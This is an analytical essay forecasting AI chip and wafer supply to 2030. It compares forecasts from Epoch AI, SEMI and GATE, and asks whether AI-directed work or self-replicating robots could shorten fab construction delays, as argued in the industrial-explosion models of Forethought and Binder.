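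Ho and colleagues also roughly estimate how much designers could gain with today's transistors. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it does in a clock cycle. They guess that at least a third of these, about 49,000, serve 16-bit arithmetic, while a bare multiplier might need only 4,800. Replacing that third of the chip with bare multipliers would give about ten times as much 16-bit arithmetic per wafer, the bottom of Bostrom's range. Filling the whole chip with them would give about 31 times as much. But multipliers need other circuits to supply them with numbers, so a working chip would gain less.

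## Forecasts of chip supply to 2030, and whether AI would shorten the delays

By late 2026, AI companies had most of the world's N3 wafers and nearly all its high-bandwidth memory. No chip built for a single model had shown a large gain in output per wafer. Growth from then to 2030 depends mostly on how fast chipmakers can build new plants.

### Forecasts from 2024 and 2025

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated, in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, that the number of AI chips made each year would grow by a factor of 1.3 to 2 annually. Over several years that range becomes very wide. Pilz and colleagues extended it and got between 7.4 million and 144 million chips in 2030. Both ends roughly fit a start of 1.15 million chips in 2023 and seven years of steady growth:

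1.15 million × 1.3⁷ ≈ 7.2 million

1.15 million × 2⁷ ≈ 147 million

Growth has been faster than the forecast range. On the fastest path, the industry would have made 2.3 million AI chips in 2024, but Nvidia alone sold 2.63 million in the first nine months of that year. In 2025 the four largest designers used about 380,000 advanced wafers. At the H100's 39 finished dies per wafer, that is nearly 15 million dies, or about 7.4 million chips if every chip had two dies. By this rough count, the industry reached the low forecast for 2030 five years early.

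SEMI (2025) forecast factory capacity instead of chip output. In June 2025 it expected capacity at 7 nm and below to rise by 69 per cent, from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028. That is about 14 per cent a year, twice the rate it expected for 300 mm fabs as a whole. Its figures for the years in between imply growth of 15 per cent in 2025 and 18 per cent in 2026, then 10 per cent a year in 2027 and 2028.

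The slowdown at the end of SEMI's forecast now looks unlikely. SEMI expected all chipmakers together to spend a little over $50 billion on equipment for advanced processes in 2028. TSMC's budget for 2026 already included $42 billion to $51 billion for advanced processes, though this covers buildings as well as machines. After SEMI published its figures, TSMC also nearly doubled its forecast of the tools it would need. Most of the extra plants will open in 2027 and 2028, so they could raise SEMI's total for 2028 but can add little to the total for 2026.

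Higher spending doesn't buy proportionally more chips, because prices have risen too. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* attributes most of the growth in the whole chip market to higher prices and puts growth in constant dollars at only 11 per cent.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* forecasts growth for the largest AI companies. That growth could continue even if the total supply of chips grew slowly, because these companies would buy chips that would otherwise go to smaller buyers.

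Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, projects how many AI systems with traits such as stable goals and a personality will exist by 2050. He expects demand to limit their number more than chip supply will, because the industry has kept up with demand for processors for half a century. That assumption is reasonable for 2050 but much weaker over one to five years, since car companies ran short of chips in 2021 and AI companies did in 2026.

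### What happens when AI's share stops rising

In 2025 the computing that the industry added grew about 2.7-fold, which the accounting identity splits into three factors:

1.53 (wafers) × 1.41 (AI's share) × 1.25 (computing per wafer) ≈ 2.7

If wafers grow at SEMI's rate, AI's share stays fixed and computing per wafer improves as it did in 2025, the result is

1.14 × 1.00 × 1.25 ≈ 1.43

Additions would then grow by 43 per cent a year instead of 170 per cent.

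When this happens depends on which wafers are counted. AI used only 10 per cent of all wafers at 3 to 5 nm in 2025, and if that share grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, it would reach half in about 2030. On N3, where the main designers are concentrated, SemiAnalysis expected AI to use 86 per cent of wafers by 2027, leaving little more to take from other users. The designers could get more capacity on N2. SEMI forecast that capacity at 2 nm and below would grow from under 200,000 wafers a month in 2025 to over 500,000 in 2028. Phone makers will use much of it first, and AI companies could then outbid them, as they did at 5 nm and 3 nm. AI has little room to increase its share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because accelerators already used 90 per cent of the HBM market in 2025.

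The next table shows how the total stock of AI computing would grow at different rates. It starts from about 39 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, which is Epoch AI's estimate of 15 million a year earlier multiplied by 2.6. Of the 39 million, 24 million were new that year. The table does not subtract retired chips.

| Yearly growth in wafers | Yearly growth in AI's share | Growth in additions | Stock at the end of 2030 |
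|---|---|---|---|
| 1.53 times | 1.41 times | 2.7 times | 2.0 billion |
| 1.30 times | None | 1.63 times | 410 million |
| 1.14 times | None | 1.43 times | 290 million |

The first row continues the 2025 trend. That would require five and a half times as many advanced wafers in 2030 as in 2026, with AI's share four times as large. TSMC's and ASML's plans fall far short of that many wafers.

The middle row is more plausible. Chipmakers had an estimated 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026. If ASML makes 65, then 85, then 110 machines a year, as it has planned or is considering, the number installed will grow by roughly a quarter each year. The new machines are faster, so the number of wafers chipmakers can print might grow by about 30 per cent a year.

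Even in the slowest row, the stock of computing is more than seven times as large in 2030 as in 2026. It grows by 88 per cent in 2027, then by 67, 57 and 52 per cent in the next three years. The slowdown would be hard to see at first, because additions in 2026 were so large compared with the existing stock.

Computing per wafer is the least certain of the three factors. The figure of 1.25 comes from a single year in which Nvidia stayed on the same family of processes. If computing per wafer grew 1.5 times a year and wafers grew at SEMI's rate, additions would grow by 71 per cent a year. A new design that gave ten times as much useful work per wafer would change the totals far more, but it would be a one-off gain.

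### How GATE puts a price on haste

All these scenarios treat the growth of wafer supply as given, but a buyer who offers more money can get somewhat faster growth. *GATE*, the economic model that takes its construction times from VerWey, estimates how much more money that would take.

Let g be the computing built in a year as a share of the existing stock, so that g = 0.5 means adding half as much again. A buyer who purchases a few chips pays the plain price. If the whole world expands at rate g, the average cost of the new computing, as a multiple of the plain price, is

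((1 + a × g)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × g)

Here a is the adjustment timescale in years, and χ (the Greek letter chi) sets how steeply the cost rises. *GATE* uses a = 2 and χ = 4. To add computing equal to the whole stock in a year (g = 1), the cost is

(3⁴ − 1) ÷ 8 = 10

times the plain price. Ordinary capital, such as office buildings and lorries, has an exponent of only 2 in the model. *GATE* chose a higher one for computing because the supply chain for AI chips is intricate and hard to expand.

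Two years is about right for a new fab to produce its first wafers, but too short for it to reach full output. The table compares *GATE*'s usual timescale with four years, the longest it allows.

| Computing built in a year, as a share of the stock | Cost with a two-year timescale | Cost with a four-year timescale |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.3 times the plain price | 1.8 times |
| 25 per cent | 2 times | 3.75 times |
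| 50 per cent | 3.75 times | 10 times |
| 100 per cent | 10 times | 39 times |

Another way to read the formula is to ask how much a fixed budget buys. If the world spends the plain price of its entire stock in one year, it gets only 37 per cent more computing, and the other 63 per cent of the money goes on the cost of haste. (*GATE* gives its own example, with a one-year timescale and an exponent of 2, and says about 70 per cent is lost. Its formula gives 27 per cent.)

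Prices in the boom so far don't fit *GATE*'s formula. The stock of AI computing has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Under the model's usual settings, that growth should have raised the cost to about 14 times the plain price, which is based on an H100 at about $40,000. But in early 2024, when Nvidia's sales of computing were more than tripling in a year, the H100 sold for about $25,000.

Reallocation explains much of the difference. *GATE* has a single stock of computing that grows through investment, so it can't represent an AI company buying wafers that a phone maker would otherwise have used. Those wafers came from existing plants at nearly their old price. The formula should fit better once AI's share can't rise much further and each extra chip needs new capacity. The tripling of phone-memory prices since early 2025 suggests that memory has started to reach this point.

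*GATE* also uses a price in place of a delay, so its formula lets a buyer with enough money get any amount of computing this year. In practice, buyers can't get wafers from a plant that doesn't exist yet, whatever they offer. The model is therefore more useful for estimating average growth over several years than for the first year or two of a surge.

### Could AI build the plants faster?

The forecasts so far assume that people will keep designing, building and running the plants. Bostrom expected superintelligence to change this, with the delay in building plants "radically compressed". Later authors have tried to work out how this could happen.

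Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages that might follow once AI can do human cognitive work. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots replace those workers and build more robots. Finally, tiny machines build almost anything, but that technology is too distant to matter in the medium term. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), who wrote the paper, call it a rough research note.

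In the first stage, Forethought imagines that AI plans the work of whole companies and constantly advises workers, who wear cameras and microphones. The best manual workers produce perhaps 2 to 6 times as much as average ones, and the top companies are about three times as productive as the average. People who lose office jobs could also move into manual work, which might double output. From these figures, Forethought estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold. The online forum summary of *The Industrial Explosion* says this could take only a few years.

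Chip plants probably have much less to gain from better workers. Robots already move the wafers, and the machines run nearly all the time. A plant at 95 per cent utilisation can't make ten times as many wafers with the same machines, however skilled its technicians are. Better workers could help more during construction. At TSMC's first Arizona fab, which was short of skilled installers, an AI that guided less experienced workers might have saved months.

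Suppose a new American fab takes five years from the first permit application to full output. The table gives invented, fairly optimistic times for the same project with very capable AI and no robots.

| Stage | Now | With AI | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | 12 months | 6 months | Official reviews |
| Shell and clean room | 18 months | 9 months | Concrete, pipework and inspections |
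| Tool installation and qualification | 12 months | 9 months | Moving the tools in and running test wafers |
| Ramp | 18 months | 9 months | About three months for each wafer |
| Total | 60 months | 33 months | |

The limit is clearest in the ramp. AI could find the cause of a defect in minutes and suggest a better experiment, so engineers might need three cycles of experiments instead of six. But each cycle would still take about three months. To avoid the wait, AI would have to predict the result without making the wafer, which would require a very accurate simulation of how the steps affect each other.

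Shortening the delays Bostrom describes would change the supply of chips even if they didn't shrink to weeks. Halving them would more than double the plant's medium-term output. By the formula in the section on construction times, a fab that starts production after 42 months and then ramps up for 18 produces only nine months' worth of full output in its first five years. With the shorter times, it produces about two years and seven months' worth, or 3.5 times as much.

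The example assumes, however, that the machines arrive on time. If AI helped every chipmaker finish its clean rooms early but ASML's output stayed the same, the new rooms would stand partly empty. AI would also have to speed up ASML, Zeiss and their suppliers. AI might help Zeiss train new workers quickly, but Zeiss would still need the equipment and time to coat and polish each mirror.

An engineer who develops AI for an American chip plant has guessed at a much smaller effect. If AI did all office work at ten times human speed, he expected advanced capacity to grow by about 17 to 18 per cent a year over the next two or three years, instead of 14 per cent. After three years, total capacity would be only 8 to 11 per cent higher than without AI. A small effect makes sense over such a short period, since most of the plants and machines that will be in use by then are already on order. Over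 five years, savings of the size in the table would have a larger effect.

So far, TSMC's experience with software fits the engineer's view better. Its tools for matching new machines to old ones cut approval times by more than 20 per cent, but approval is only one stage. However, those tools are far less capable than the AI that either side has in mind.

### Robots that build robots

The larger forecasts depend on robots. Forethought estimates how quickly robots could double in number with today's physical technology if AI controlled them as well as people control their own bodies.

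One estimate values a robot's work by comparing it with that of an American manual worker, who earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with AI in control, might do twice as much per hour, which would make its work worth $240,000 a year. If a robot costs $100,000 to make, five months of its work would cover the cost of a second one.

The estimate of a five-month doubling time ignores the factories. The cost of making a robot today includes only a small charge for the building and machines, because the maker spreads their cost over about ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the maker would have to recover the cost of each new factory in one year, and this part of a robot's cost would be ten times as high. Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks instead of one to two years. Allowing for both problems gives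 a doubling time of one to two years. Cheaper AI labour in the supply chain might reduce it to about one year.

A second estimate compares the yearly output of American factories with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022 the output was worth about half as much as the buildings and equipment, so factories that made only more factories would double in about two years. Forethought again estimates that this would take a year or less with AI in charge. For comparison, the number of robots in the world last took six years to double.

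*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) does the second calculation in much more detail. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Steelmakers need ore and electricity, for example, and power stations need steel. If machines do all the work and producers put everything back into making more machines, the tables imply a maximum rate at which the whole system can grow.

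The calculation is easy for an economy with only one product. If $100 worth of machines makes $79 worth of extra machines a year after replacing those that wear out, the growth rate is 0.79 a year. With continuous reinvestment,

doubling time = 0.69 ÷ growth rate

which gives about ten and a half months. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of a longer series, Binder starts with free labour and adds one cost at a time. The figures below assume that factories run around the clock, with stops for maintenance.

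| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in building and installing | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Some output for people to consume | 0.32 | 26 months |

Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. A delay holds back a fast-growing economy, because steel in an unfinished factory could have been used to make more steel. But materials wait on average for only about half the construction time, because builders use them gradually.

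Chip plants are much slower than this. A three-year build ties up the average dollar for about 18 months, and an 18-month ramp adds about nine more. The total, about 27 months, is slightly longer than the two years that Binder tried as the longest delay for buildings. With that two-year delay and half a year for equipment, and without the higher mining and energy costs, the growth rate is 0.46 a year. At that rate the economy could in principle still double in about 18 months, even if every factory took nearly as long to build as a fab.

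### The first few years

The maximum rate applies to an economy that already makes the right mix of goods, which today's economy doesn't. Machinery accounts for 17 per cent of output in the fast-growing economy, compared with about 1 per cent in the United States now. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long the change would take if people's consumption stayed at its present level.

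Output of machinery and metals would double within months, because so little of today's economy makes them. Energy would grow slowest of the essential sectors, because it is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment. If producers reinvested half of all output and new capital took half a year to become useful, energy output would double in 4.3 years and double again 2.3 years later. If they reinvested 30 per cent and the delay were one year, the first doubling would take almost seven years.

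Doubling in 4.3 years means average growth of 17 per cent a year, not much more than SEMI's 14 per cent for advanced chip capacity. Chipmaking might grow faster than energy, as machinery does in the model, but the comparison shows that little of the explosion would come in the first few years. If full automation arrived at the start of 2027, energy would first double in 2031. Growth would then be far faster than in any forecast based on today's industry.

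Proponents of explosive growth also expect the speed-up in chip production to come late. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes between AI that improves software and AI that speeds up chip production, and says chip production will probably be automated last and have the longest delays. Shiller thinks that even if human-level AI arrived by 2027, forecasts for 2030 would be reasonably reliable, because such AI wouldn't immediately remove infrastructure and supply-chain limits.

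Since 2022 the stock of AI computing has grown faster than Binder's automated economy would if its factories stopped only for maintenance. Even with free labour, that economy would grow about 2.3-fold a year. A small industry can triple by taking wafers, workers and electricity from other industries, but an entire economy has to produce them itself.

### Would chips hold up the robots?

Binder doubts that semiconductors would be a bottleneck. Commenting as djbinder, he argues that they are only a small part of the capital such an economy needs, and that the economy could compensate for long delays by giving the industry more capacity. But he says he hasn't investigated this in detail, and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector of his data.

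This gap is serious because the model of the first few years has only 71 sectors, so the sector that contains chips also contains many ordinary products. The model allows that sector to grow if its total capital is large enough. It can't represent the fact that only one company can make the mirrors for EUV machines. These mirrors are a tiny share of output, but they are scarcer than money or steel, and a shortage of mirrors could delay the rest of production.

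The price of computing matters less than its quantity in such a shortage, but it can still slow growth considerably. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, making robots and the computing for each worker ten times as expensive cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18. Growth would still be very fast, but Binder understates the slowdown in writing that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would have no significant effect.

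How many chips the economy needs depends on how much computing it takes to match a human brain, which nobody knows. Binder uses an estimate by Carlsmith that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough. A person works only about a quarter of the hours in a year, so replacing one worker takes about 0.23 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on average. An H100 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second at its peak, enough for almost nine workers. At the end of 2026, the world's 39 million H100-equivalents could replace about 340 million workers if they did nothing else and always ran at peak speed.

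Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. If replacing a worker takes 100 times as much computing as the central estimate, the same chips could replace only 3.4 million workers, and every robot factory would have to compete for chips with existing AI services. The speed of the industrial explosion would then depend on how fast fabs could be built, which the explosion was supposed to increase. Binder accepts that a requirement 1,000 times higher could be a strong drag on growth, but expects the cost of running AI to fall quickly enough to remove that drag.

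### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The two sides disagree mainly about which physical delays better planning and cheaper labour can remove. Chipmakers will provide some evidence on this well before anyone builds a fully automated economy.

Ramps are a good early test of whether AI is shortening the delays, because AI can help with them without robots. If new fabs began to reach full yield after two or three cycles of wafers, at several companies and on new processes, AI would probably be replacing experiments that engineers used to run. A faster ramp at one plant would be weaker evidence, because it could have other causes. TSMC's second Arizona fab, for example, will benefit from what the company learned at the first.

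ASML's output is a harder test. The company can make 110 standard EUV machines in 2028 in its existing buildings, so reaching that number wouldn't be evidence of a large AI effect. If it made 200 a year by 2029, with Zeiss supplying over three times as many mirrors as in 2026, the argument that specialised suppliers set a firm limit would be much weaker. If chipmakers kept asking for more machines and companies throughout the supply chain used capable AI, but deliveries still took as long, the engineer's view would be more plausible.

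Construction times would test the claims about robots. Tesla's factory in Shanghai took 168 days to build, so large factories can already go up quickly when the owner, builders and government all want them to. But a fab has far stricter requirements for clean air, pure water and vibration. If robots built one in less than a year and it made chips at a normal yield, the main physical objection to faster chip supply would apply only to the machines inside the fab.
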